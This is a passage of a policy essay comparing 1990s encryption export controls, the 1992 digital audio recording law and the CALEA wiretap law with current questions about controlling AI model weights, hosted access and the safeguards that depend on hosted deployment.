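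Karn sued in September 1995, and Judge Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed that the First Amendment could cover source code, but found that the government was restricting the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas in it. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same methods from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he said courts should not judge.

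Richey distinguished the book from the disk by relying on Karn's own concession that the printed code took more time and effort to use. That was true only for the first person abroad who typed or scanned the code, because everyone after that could copy the resulting file. Karn used "Only Americans Can Type!" as the heading of his web page, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), to mock the government's position.

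An appeals court returned the case to the lower court in January 1997 because responsibility for such exports had moved to the Commerce Department, which then also refused a licence. The lower court ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed for someone who wanted a working encryption system. It never ruled on this, because new regulations in January 2000 lifted the restrictions on exporting the disk and Karn agreed to end the case.

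### PGP in print

Others were already using the exemption for books to export a complete program. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free software for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read. Zimmermann wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that the publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that it could export the book, but got no answer. He heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree. Hortmann, a mathematician in Bremen who was rebuilding the program from the book, wrote in a 1995 post, *new source of PGP sourcecode*, that international booksellers didn't seem to care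 about the uncertainty.

The method worked for a much larger program two years later. Activists took PGP 5, printed in 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, to Norway and scanned it. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) describes how about 80 volunteers corrected the scanning errors. The corrected code compiled, which gave Europeans a legal copy. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that an illegal copy, presumably taken from MIT's American download page, had already appeared on a Dutch server.

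When the Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996, it was aware of the weakness. It kept the exemption for printed code but reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Restricting printed code would have meant requiring export licenses for books, which would have been hard to defend under the First Amendment.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 to challenge the controls more broadly. Bernstein had written Snuffle, which turned a one-way hash function, a function that reduces data to a short value from which nobody can work out the original, into an encryption system. The government controlled encryption systems but not hash functions, and Bernstein partly wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. The State Department had at first demanded a licence for Bernstein's academic paper on Snuffle as well as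 the code, but it dropped the demand for the paper after the lawsuit was filed.

Bernstein won in the district court and again in May 1999 in the federal appeals court for the western states, by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The majority therefore held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It found the system unconstitutional because officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, faced no firm final deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

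The appeals court withdrew this ruling in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the rules changed in January 2000, the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that a government lawyer promised not to enforce several remaining provisions, and that the judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether they were constitutional.

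Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for an electronic version. Junger lost in the district court, but on appeal *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, April 2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. National security could still justify regulating it, if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. This is the ruling that survived, but it did not strike down the controls. The court sent the case back for a decision on the amended regulations.

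### From 40 bits to any length

The government relaxed its limits on encryption exports in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* gives most of the details, and Diffie and Landau describe the first stage.

| Date | Exports the government made easier |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with 40-bit keys that used either of two approved methods |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop key recovery within two years |
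| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one technical review |

Under key recovery, a third party would hold a spare key that the police could obtain. Few customers wanted this, and by the time the government dropped the idea, customers expected 128-bit keys. Moving the controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996 changed less than it seemed to, because the staff moved too and many of the old conditions still applied.

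The 2000 rules regulated exports by product and customer instead of by key length. A company could ship a retail product if the government had not responded within 30 days. People who posted free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department. Stricter rules remained for many sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, which are the main targets of American interception. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained restricted.

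### Why the government gave way

The White House announced the reform four months after Fletcher's ruling, and fear of a Supreme Court defeat may explain the reform's lenient treatment of public source code. But the ruling covered only source code and expressly left object code undecided, so it can't explain why the government also freed retail software, which companies normally sold as object code.

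Commercial pressure better explains the retail reform. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. The bill had passed through five committees, though two had rewritten it to allow strict controls, and was headed to the full House when Vice President Al Gore announced the reform. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By changing the rules itself, the administration also avoided a law that would have limited its power. Giacomello credits an "accidental" alliance of technology companies and civil liberties groups with winning the argument in democracies generally.

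Foreign supply of encryption mattered most at the end of this period. In June 2000 the European Union removed controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July so that its companies could compete. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that the international agreement on export controls had never restricted public-domain encryption software.

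Diffie and Landau consider the internet the most conspicuous cause, because it created demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. They add that volunteers in many countries wrote open-source programs, so officials had no single manufacturer to hold responsible. These pressures reinforced one another, and nobody can say how long the controls would have lasted if one had been absent.

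Diffie had supported Bernstein in court, yet he and Landau judge that the export control policy worked for forty of its fifty years. It also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use, because many companies found it too expensive to make separate domestic and foreign versions. C2Net had its encryption written abroad, but Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes C2Net's founder as recalling that most other companies sold weakened products to foreign customers. Four weeks after the rules changed in 2000, Mozilla's developers could use newly released source code for securing web connections and email. The controls had worked much better on companies with products to sell and reputations to protect than on volunteers who scanned printed source code.

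### Published weights and hosted access

In the 1990s, US export rules exempted most publicly available software, but not encryption software. The general exemption for published software and technology still exists, and it shaped the first American attempt to control model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

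Publishing a model would have exempted it from this rule, as publication had exempted Schneier's book from the munitions list. The 2025 distinction made more practical sense, since a licence requirement can't keep a file from people who can already download it. But a developer who couldn't get a licence to sell a model to one foreign customer could, in principle, have avoided the requirement by publishing it for anyone to download.

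The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 treated hosted access as an export. The encryption rules had also defined exports broadly, and posting a program online counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. However, a foreigner who downloaded such a program got a copy of it, while a user of Fable 5 gets only its answers. The 1999 reform also let foreigners work on encryption for American companies without a licence, whereas the 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

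*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) also revives Karn's argument about foreign availability. It takes the order's quick reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. Other models could find the flaws that had prompted the order, but the government lifted it only after Anthropic made commitments on security.

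Requiring a licence to publish weights would reopen the question raised in Bernstein. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The old rulings are hard to apply to weights because Fletcher and Martin relied on programmers' ability to read source code. At one character per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages, and, as with object code, nobody could learn how the model works by reading them. Fletcher's objections to the licensing procedure are easier to apply, and a government could meet them by setting firm deadlines and letting developers challenge a refusal in court.

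### Hardware that encryption did not need

PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so anyone with a copy could use it fully. Someone who downloads K3 needs about twenty data-centre processors, owned or rented, to run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Processors are an obvious candidate, because a government can restrict their sale even when it can't restrict the file, and large hosting companies are another. Neither would have helped against PGP, because the United States could hardly have stopped selling personal computers to the world.

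The comparison with PGP is closer for small models such as gpt-oss-20b, which many laptops can run. Cheaper hardware and better compression will let laptops run more models, although the most capable ones will probably still need data centres.

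## The American digital audio recording law of 1992

In 1992 Congress passed a law to limit digital copying of music, but deliberately left out personal computers. By 1999 people were doing much of their copying on computers, and a court had ruled that the law also didn't cover a portable player filled from a computer.

### The bargain over digital tape

Each time music is copied from one cassette to another, the copy has more hiss. Digital audio tape (DAT), which electronics companies introduced in the 1980s, removed this problem. People could make thousands of near-perfect copies from one purchased disc, even by copying other copies, and record companies feared that these would replace sales.

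The law on home copying was unsettled. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in the Betamax case that people could record television broadcasts to watch later. Edwards (2020) recounts in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies v. DENSO International America* that electronics companies thought the ruling covered nearly all home taping, while songwriters and record companies thought it covered little beyond television. The record companies threatened to sue anyone who sold DAT recorders to consumers.

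An early technical solution failed. CBS Records proposed Copycode, which marked the sound itself so that a chip in the recorder would block copying. Government engineers found that it sometimes blocked unmarked recordings and sometimes allowed marked ones to be copied. They also found that it degraded the sound and was easy to get around.

In 1989 the manufacturers and record companies agreed on a different copy-control system, but songwriters and music publishers objected because they would receive no payment, and some of them sued Sony. The industries added royalties to the agreement in 1991, and Congress turned it into the Audio Home Recording Act. When he signed the act in October 1992, Bush (1992) said it would prevent "unfettered copying of digital audio tapes".

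The Act (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 101*) requires manufacturers to build copy control into every recorder it covers or face damages of up to $2,500 per device. Manufacturers and importers also pay a royalty of 2% of their price for each recorder and 3% for blank tapes and discs. The royalty on a recorder with one deck was at least $1 and at most $8, so the royalty on an $800 recorder was $8 instead of $16. Record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers share the money. In return, nobody can sue a manufacturer for copyright infringement for selling a covered recorder, or a consumer for using one to make noncommercial copies of music.

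### How the copy control worked

The Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) let people copy the music they had bought but not copy the copies. A digital music signal carried two marks alongside the sound. One showed whether anyone claimed copyright, and the other showed whether the source was an original or a copy. The recorder read both marks and followed a simple rule:

| Copyright claimed? | Source | What the recorder did |
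|---|---|---|
| No | Original or copy | Recorded it, and left the new tape free to copy |
| Yes | Original | Recorded it, and marked the new tape as a copy |
| Yes | Copy | Refused to record |

The owner of a disc could therefore make any number of tapes from it, but nobody could make a digital copy of those tapes. Suppose that the owner makes ten copies, and that everyone who receives a copy makes ten more. After three rounds there are

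10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 copies

With SCMS there are only the first ten, unless the owner makes more.

If a signal had no marks, the recorder accepted it and marked the new tape as a copyrighted original. It did the same with sound from a microphone or an old cassette player. A band that recorded its own concert could copy that tape, but not the copies, even though it owned all the rights.

The marks did not scramble the music, so they had no effect on a machine that ignored them. Philip Greenspun, a research assistant at MIT, told senators about a circuit he had built in 1989 that removed the marks by accident, because it kept only the data that affected the sound. Its four chips cost less than $10 in total. The Act banned the sale of devices made mainly to defeat the system, but SCMS also depended on consumers owning recorders they couldn't easily alter.

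### Why the definitions left out computers

The Act covers a recorder only if its recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose of" copying digital music for private use. A personal computer with a disc drive can make the same copies, but people buy computers mainly for other things. The Act therefore covers a CD recorder sold separately for copying music but not the same recorder built into a computer.

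Another definition excludes the computer's hard drive, which is full of programs and documents. A covered recorder has to copy a "digital musical recording", such as a music CD or tape. The Act defines this as an object containing "only sounds" and minor related material, and excludes any object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed".

Earlier drafts of the law used a broader term, "phonorecord", which can be any object that stores sounds, even if it stores other things too. Edwards explains that Congress replaced the term after consulting the computer and telecommunications industries, because it might have extended the law to technology it was not meant to cover. The Senate's report on the bill confirmed that a typical personal computer would be exempt.

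CCIA's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2019), which several technology and civil liberties groups joined, explains what computer makers wanted. They expected SCMS to slow computers down, because it would have required them to search every stream of data for copy marks. The Act also allowed the Secretary of Commerce to approve other copy-control systems, and computer makers did not want an official designing their products. They preferred to rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission or payment and was the legal doctrine behind the Betamax ruling.

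Congress tried to allow for new technology. The Act covers later kinds of music recorder as well as DAT, and manufacturers could use another copy-control system if it worked equally well with SCMS. The European marking code similarly accepts alternatives to its listed techniques. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing a year before the bill became law, Senator Orrin Hatch was pleased that it would apply to "all digital recording technologies" (*The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991*, 1992). Greenspun predicted at the same hearing that multimedia computers would make the bill's distinctions between devices "laughable" before digital recorders were common enough to matter. He expected nearly all personal computers to handle digital audio by the end of the decade.

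### The Rio case

In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued Diamond Multimedia, the maker of a portable music player called the Rio, which held about an hour of music. Its owner stored songs on a computer in the MP3 format, which makes audio files about twelve times smaller, and then copied them to the Rio through a cable. The Rio had no SCMS, and Diamond paid no royalties on it.

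The trial court thought that the Act covered the Rio. It still refused to stop the sales because royalties could make up for any harm, according to a summary by Internet Library. In June 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states also let the sales continue, but for a different reason. O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, reasoned from the definitions:

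1. A covered device must be able to copy a digital musical recording, either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast.
2. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive.
3. A hard drive contains programs and databases as well as songs, so it is not a digital musical recording.
4. The Rio therefore could not copy a digital musical recording directly.
5. It could not record a transmission either.
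6. The Act therefore did not cover the Rio, and Diamond owed neither copy control nor royalties.

The RIAA disputed the fifth step, arguing that someone could record a song from the radio, load it onto a computer and then copy it to the Rio, which would hold an indirect copy of a transmission. O'Scannlain answered that this reading made little sense, because the Act would then restrict indirect recordings of a broadcast but allow unlimited recording straight from the radio.

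The trial court had worried that if hard drives were exempt, the maker of any recorder could escape the Act by having the music pass through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Computers did not have to read or pass on the copy marks, so people could use them to "launder" files.

Adding SCMS to the Rio would also have achieved little. MP3 files generally carried no marks, so a recorder with SCMS would have accepted them and labelled its copies as originals, which other recorders could then copy again. Owners could move a memory card from one Rio to another, but the Rio could not send its files to any other device, so in this respect it allowed less copying than the Act permitted for recorders with SCMS.

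O'Scannlain also approved of Rio owners moving songs from a computer to the player, which he compared to recording a television programme to watch later. He considered it typical noncommercial personal use, which the Act was supposed to protect. This part of the opinion wasn't needed to decide the case, because the RIAA had sued the manufacturer, not its customers.

Diamond's victory may have weakened its customers' legal position. The Act protects people who make digital copies only if they use covered recorders or media. Since the Rio was not covered, its owners probably had to rely on fair use if anyone sued them.

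### After the Rio

Napster, a service that let people copy MP3 files from one another's computers, tried to use the Act's protection for home copying. A government brief published by the U.S. Copyright Office objected that this would upset the exchange on which the Act was based. Congress had given the protection to owners of covered recorders, but Napster users' computers had no copy control and earned the music industry no royalties. In 2001 the appeals court that had decided the Rio case rejected Napster's defence because the Act doesn't cover downloads to hard drives. Record companies could therefore use ordinary copyright law against file sharing, even though the 1992 controls did not apply to it.

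The law still required SCMS in DAT, Digital Compact Cassette and MiniDisc recorders, but consumers abandoned all three formats. Royalty payments peaked at $5.2 million in 2000 and fell to about $2.4 million in 2005. For comparison, the RIAA claimed in the Rio case that older forms of piracy cost the industry $300 million a year.

The Act may have contributed to DAT's failure by making recorders more expensive and less useful. But demand was weak before it passed. Greenspun told the senators in 1991 that DAT recorders had been on sale for three years and that cassette recorders still outsold them by more than 100 to 1. The threat of lawsuits had also discouraged manufacturers from selling cheap models, so the Act's effect is hard to separate from these earlier problems.

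A New York judge ruled that two later devices, both portable satellite radios, did fall within the definition because they could record broadcasts without a computer. Like the Rio, they stored music digitally for private listening, but the Rio copied its music from a computer.

### Recorders built into cars

In 2014 the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which distributes royalties under the Act, sued General Motors, Ford, Fiat Chrysler and three of their suppliers. The cars' entertainment systems could copy a CD to a hard drive so that the driver could play the music without the disc. Unlike the Rio, these systems copied directly from CDs, the kind of source Congress had in mind.

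The case therefore depended on the copy rather than the source. The Act describes a copy made directly from "another" digital musical recording. Edwards, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2020, concluded from the word "another" that the copy must be one too. The hard drives in the cars failed the "only sounds" test because they also held other material, such as maps, navigation software and programs for the rear-view camera.

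The Alliance replied that the music was in its own partition, a section of the drive that software treats as a separate drive. Edwards assumed this was true but held that the test applied to the whole disk. Otherwise, anyone could make an object pass by counting only the part that held music, and the words "only sounds" would exclude nothing.

The ruling applied to systems with a single hard drive used for several purposes, and claims about General Motors systems with flash memory were still pending. Oddly, the hard-drive systems fell outside the Act because they stored maps on the same disk, even though they made digital copies of CDs, which had alarmed the record companies in the 1980s. Edwards acknowledged that changes in technology might have made the 1992 bargain less attractive to the music industry, but said the industry would have to ask Congress to change it.

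### A mistake or the price of agreement

Critics of the Act disagree about what was wrong with it. CCIA quotes Monica Zhang, who argues that Congress was short-sighted and that the Act's narrow wording couldn't keep up with technology, which suggests that Congress should have written a broader definition. David Nimmer, who co-wrote a standard work on copyright, objects to the whole law, which suggests that Congress should not have passed it. He calls its focus on DAT misguided because the expected boom in digital tape never happened.

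The narrow definition was deliberate. In the Rio case, Diamond submitted a sworn statement from someone who had taken part in the negotiations, who said that excluding computers was part of the compromise and that the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the law without it. Diamond and CCIA both had an interest in saying so, but the Senate's report and the change from "phonorecord" support their account. Nobody can know whether the bill would have passed over the industry's objections. An earlier bill on home taping failed in the 1980s, when the affected industries were still fighting one another.

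A broader definition might not have controlled much copying either. Greenspun expected that a ten-line program could defeat the copy marks on a cheap personal computer. A computer's owner can choose its software, just as someone who downloads an AI model's weights can leave out the developer's filter. Enforcement would also have harmed people who never copied music. CCIA points out that a computer can't search encrypted internet traffic for copy marks without first defeating the encryption that protects it. Congress gave up a control that probably would have worked badly on computers, and in return computer makers could add music functions without a licence, a royalty or a copy-control chip.

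The argument for leaving out computers is weaker for royalties, because a payment collected at the time of sale doesn't depend on what the owner later does with the machine. Congress used the same definition of a recorder for royalties and for copy control, so neither applied when copying moved to computers. Congress could have charged a small royalty on computers without requiring SCMS in them. But Greenspun objected that most people would be paying for copying they didn't do, and estimated that less than 1% of the data on future home equipment would be copyrighted material outside fair use.

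Europe's experience suggests that broader royalties also lead to disputes. Many European countries charge levies on copying equipment and blank media, and companies have fought long court cases over whether the levies apply to computers and other devices with several uses, and at what rate. Finland replaced its levy with a government fund in 2014, partly because its parliament found the list of products too tied to particular technologies.

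Congress could also have let an agency extend the Act to new kinds of recorder, as it did for telephone networks in its wiretap law two years later. That would have helped with the Rio, which nobody had foreseen in detail. But computer makers had refused to give the Commerce Secretary influence over their product designs, and they would probably have fought such a clause as hard as they had fought being covered by the original Act.

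## The American wiretap law of 1994 and internet telephony

In October 1994, two years after the recording law, Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. This time it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, extend the law to services that replaced the telephone. In 2005 the FCC used that power to cover internet calling, which hardly existed in 1994.

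### Why wiretaps were failing

For most of the twentieth century, a pair of copper wires ran from each home towards the telephone exchange. According to *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, a wiretap once meant connecting a listening device to the circuit for one number, which was simple and cheap.

Newer equipment made wiretapping harder. Digital networks turned conversations into streams of numbers and sent many of them down one line, so a device attached to that line picked up many conversations mixed together. Calls that the exchange forwarded to another phone never reached the suspect's own wires. Mobile phones had no wires to tap, so police had to use the company's switching centre, which could run only a limited number of taps at once.

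The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) is the report on the bill that became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The report lists 183 cases in which police had trouble carrying out wiretaps. In 54 of them the mobile network lacked capacity for taps, in 33 the police could not capture the dialled digits at the same time as the audio, and in only ten was the problem call forwarding.

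The FBI expanded this list after critics doubted there was a problem, and shared the details with Congress only in confidence. The list leaves out successful wiretaps, so readers can't tell from it what share failed. However, Congress's auditors interviewed telephone companies and equipment makers and confirmed that police had trouble tapping several services. The telephone companies' own spokesman conceded that new services would probably prevent many wiretaps.

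### What carriers had to build

Police already had the power to tap phones under a 1968 law, and since 1970 judges had been able to order companies to help. No court had decided whether a company also had to design its network so that taps would work. CALEA settled this without giving police any new power to listen. A carrier must be able to do four things:

1. Separate a suspect's communications from everyone else's.
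2. Identify where those communications come from and where they go.
3. Deliver this material to the police at a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this without alerting the suspect or exposing other customers' communications.

Congress left the choice of equipment to the industry. Early drafts would have banned any service that police couldn't tap, but the committee's bill barred police from dictating a network's design or blocking a new feature. Industry bodies would write technical standards, and a carrier that followed them would count as compliant.

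The bill authorised at least $500 million for adapting existing equipment. If the government didn't pay, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. A carrier employee also had to switch on each tap at the exchange, so that police could not start one remotely by themselves.

### The exemption and the replacement clause

Earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee said meant every business and institution in the country. Congress narrowed the duty to "telecommunications carriers", mainly companies that carry communications for the public for a fee. It exempted private networks, such as those connecting cash machines. It also exempted "information services", which let customers store, retrieve or process information "via telecommunications". The committee's examples included email, America Online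 and internet service providers.

Police could still get a court order to tap an exempt service, and its owner had to cooperate, but nobody had to design the service for tapping. The law could also cover only part of a service. The committee considered the transmission of an email to the provider covered but its storage in a mailbox exempt.

Congress then added the substantial replacement provision for new technology. It lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if the company provides switching or transmission, its service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, and covering it is in the public interest.

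### The 2005 order

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and internet calling. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) was the first order to rely on the replacement clause.

Some companies argued that "switching" should keep its 1994 meaning of an exchange holding a circuit open between two callers. The FCC interpreted the word to also cover routers, which direct packets of internet data to their destinations. It reasoned that the clause could otherwise hardly ever apply to advanced digital services.

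The word "substantial" was harder to interpret. In 1994 the House committee had described a service that replaced the local telephone for a substantial portion of the public in a state, which suggests that many people would have to switch before the law covered it. The FCC instead asked whether a service replaced a substantial function of one customer's telephone line. In 1994 people used that line mainly to make calls and to dial up other services, including the internet. Internet calling replaced the first function and broadband the second. This test let the FCC act before a new service became common.

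The FCC argued that a rule for all broadband providers would serve the public interest because it would not favour one competitor over another and would keep criminals from moving to whichever kind of connection was hardest to tap.

The order covers an internet calling service if its users can receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it. It then applies to all calls on that service, even those between two internet users. The FCC had first proposed to cover only "managed" services, but found that distinction unworkable. It covered both the calling company and the broadband provider because the broadband provider might not see details such as call forwarding. A café that offers its customers internet access doesn't have to comply, though the company that supplies its connection does. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access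 and Services* (2006) confirmed a deadline of 14 May 2007 to comply.

### The divided appeals court

The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, challenged the order together with other groups. They relied mainly on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines an information service in almost the same words as CALEA. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service under the 1996 law, and the Supreme Court had upheld that decision in 2005. The challengers argued that broadband must therefore be an information service under CALEA too, which would exempt it.

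The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this in June 2006 by two votes to one. Sentelle (2006), in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the majority that the two laws differ in purpose and structure. Congress meant the 1996 law to reduce regulation and CALEA to preserve wiretaps. Unlike the 1996 law, CALEA has a replacement clause, and it exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services. A broadband company could therefore have duties for the part of its service that carries data and none for email storage or web hosting.

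Under the doctrine of the time, courts accepted a regulator's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law even if they would have preferred another, so Sentelle could uphold this reading without finding it the best one.

Judge Harry Edwards dissented on broadband. An information service, by definition, reaches its customers "via telecommunications". Edwards argued that if the FCC could regulate that component separately, the exemption for information services would cover nothing. He called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook" and said it should ask Congress for a new law. But he accepted that the replacement clause could cover internet calling, because internet calling serves the same purpose as a telephone.

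The history of the law supports both judges. The House committee had exempted internet service providers by name, which supports Edwards. But it had also expected police to tap internet traffic at the telephone company that connected the customer to the network. Broadband customers no longer needed a dial-up line, so exempting broadband would have removed the tapping point Congress expected police to use. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, opposed the ruling. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports his complaint that it stretched a law meant for the telephones of 1994 to cover "the Internet of 2006".

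A regulator might find it harder to win such a case now. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a law is ambiguous. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to decide whom a law covers.

### Where the extension stopped

| Service | Does CALEA require a design that police can tap? | What police can get from a tap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary telephone calls | Yes | Sound and numbers |
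| Internet calls on a service connected to the telephone network | Yes | Sound and numbers, if the company can read them |
| Broadband connection | Yes, for the part that carries data | The customer's traffic, which may be encrypted |
| Calls on an app that connects only its own users | No | Whatever the app's owner can supply under a court order |
| Messaging software | No | The same |

Because Congress had described a function, the FCC could apply the old duty to internet calling without a new law. The FCC's order depended more on technical form than the clause did. It defined internet calling partly by its connection to the old telephone network, so an app without that connection was not covered even if people used it for all their calls. The FCC could try to apply the clause to such apps, but it would have to show that they provide switching or transmission and that the exemption for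 information services does not apply.

The House committee applied that exemption to messaging software such as Lotus Notes, an office program, and said it wanted to anticipate more advanced products. WhatsApp messages can therefore be exempt under wording that Congress wrote with the office software of 1994 in mind.

Encryption also limits what police can get under CALEA. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The House Judiciary Committee added that carriers could offer encryption they couldn't undo. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so a broadband company can do everything CALEA requires and still give police traffic they can't read.

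Congress could not solve this by extending the definition of a carrier to messaging apps unless it also changed the encryption clause. A wiretap requirement gives investigators readable conversations only if a company between the two users can read them. Similarly, Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign only because it could read the attackers' requests.

### The dispute over "going dark"

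The FBI calls its loss of access to readable communications "going dark". Police argue that a judge's order is of little use if the company can deliver only scrambled data, and that the suspects include terrorists and people who abuse children. Records of who contacted whom may identify a suspect's associates but not what they planned. Police can sometimes break into a suspect's phone instead, but this is expensive and may stop working after a software update. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, urged Congress to update CALEA, noting that most companies offering communication services had no duty to make wiretaps possible.

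Security researchers, including Diffie and Landau, reply that nobody knows how to give the police access without also creating an opening for others. If a company keeps spare keys, a thief who steals them can read many people's messages. Other governments would demand the same access, including some that imprison their critics. Criminals could switch to foreign or open-source programs, as PGP's users could in the 1990s.

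The researchers could also point to Greece, where unknown intruders in 2004 and 2005 misused the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Congress did not adopt Comey's proposal. FindLaw's *47 U.S.C. § 1001*, last updated in January 2024, still has both the replacement clause and the exemption for information services. The dispute shifted later in 2024, when American officials themselves began recommending end-to-end encryption after learning that Chinese hackers were inside the country's telephone networks.

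### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into telecommunications companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the hackers reached the systems carriers use to comply with such orders. China denied the accusations.

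A wiretap system is valuable to spies partly because it can show whom the police are watching. A foreign government that learns this can warn its agents or feed the police false information. CALEA requires a carrier employee to switch on each tap. This prevents police from acting without the carrier, but it may offer little protection from intruders who already control the carrier's computers.

The published evidence doesn't show that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems, or that these were their main target. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the group wanted broad access to the networks. Without CALEA, carriers would still have kept call records for billing, and hackers could have stolen those. The case is therefore weak evidence that CALEA caused the break-ins, but good evidence that a built-in monitoring system puts sensitive information at risk once an intruder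 is inside.

Later accounts put the number of breached companies higher. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that hackers breached at least nine large American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies. T-Mobile found its intruders early, after months of searching for suspicious activity. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

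Gallagher also found that CISA had commissioned a report that warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, and had withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because the report criticised SS7, an old system that telephone networks use to exchange instructions, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers hadn't used SS7 to get in. One said they had used it only for some early reconnaissance. Standards covering more than SS7 might still have helped.

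A congressional investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this doesn't prove that its owner took part.

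The government's response has relied heavily on advice. In December 2024 CISA (2024) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on monitoring and securing networks. In January 2025 the FCC went further and ruled that CALEA requires carriers to protect their networks from unlawful access. It withdrew that ruling in November 2025, under new leadership. Carriers still have to make wiretaps possible, but the FCC no longer interprets CALEA as imposing a general duty to keep intruders out.

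Police also have to protect what they collect. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its systems. The Associated Press reports that the system held surveillance results, including records of the numbers that suspects had called. The FBI later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). In March CNN reported that it wasn't clear whether the breach was connected to Salt Typhoon. Better security at the telephone companies would not have protected these records, because the FBI held its own copies.

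## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hosted chat provides five conditions that safeguards can depend on: the developer runs the model, sees the traffic, can tie it to an account, and can change or stop the model, and a person reads each reply. A change in deployment that removes one of these conditions should disable any safeguards that depend on it. The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, but some safeguards failed while the developer still had all its powers, and others kept working because somebody else had acquired them.

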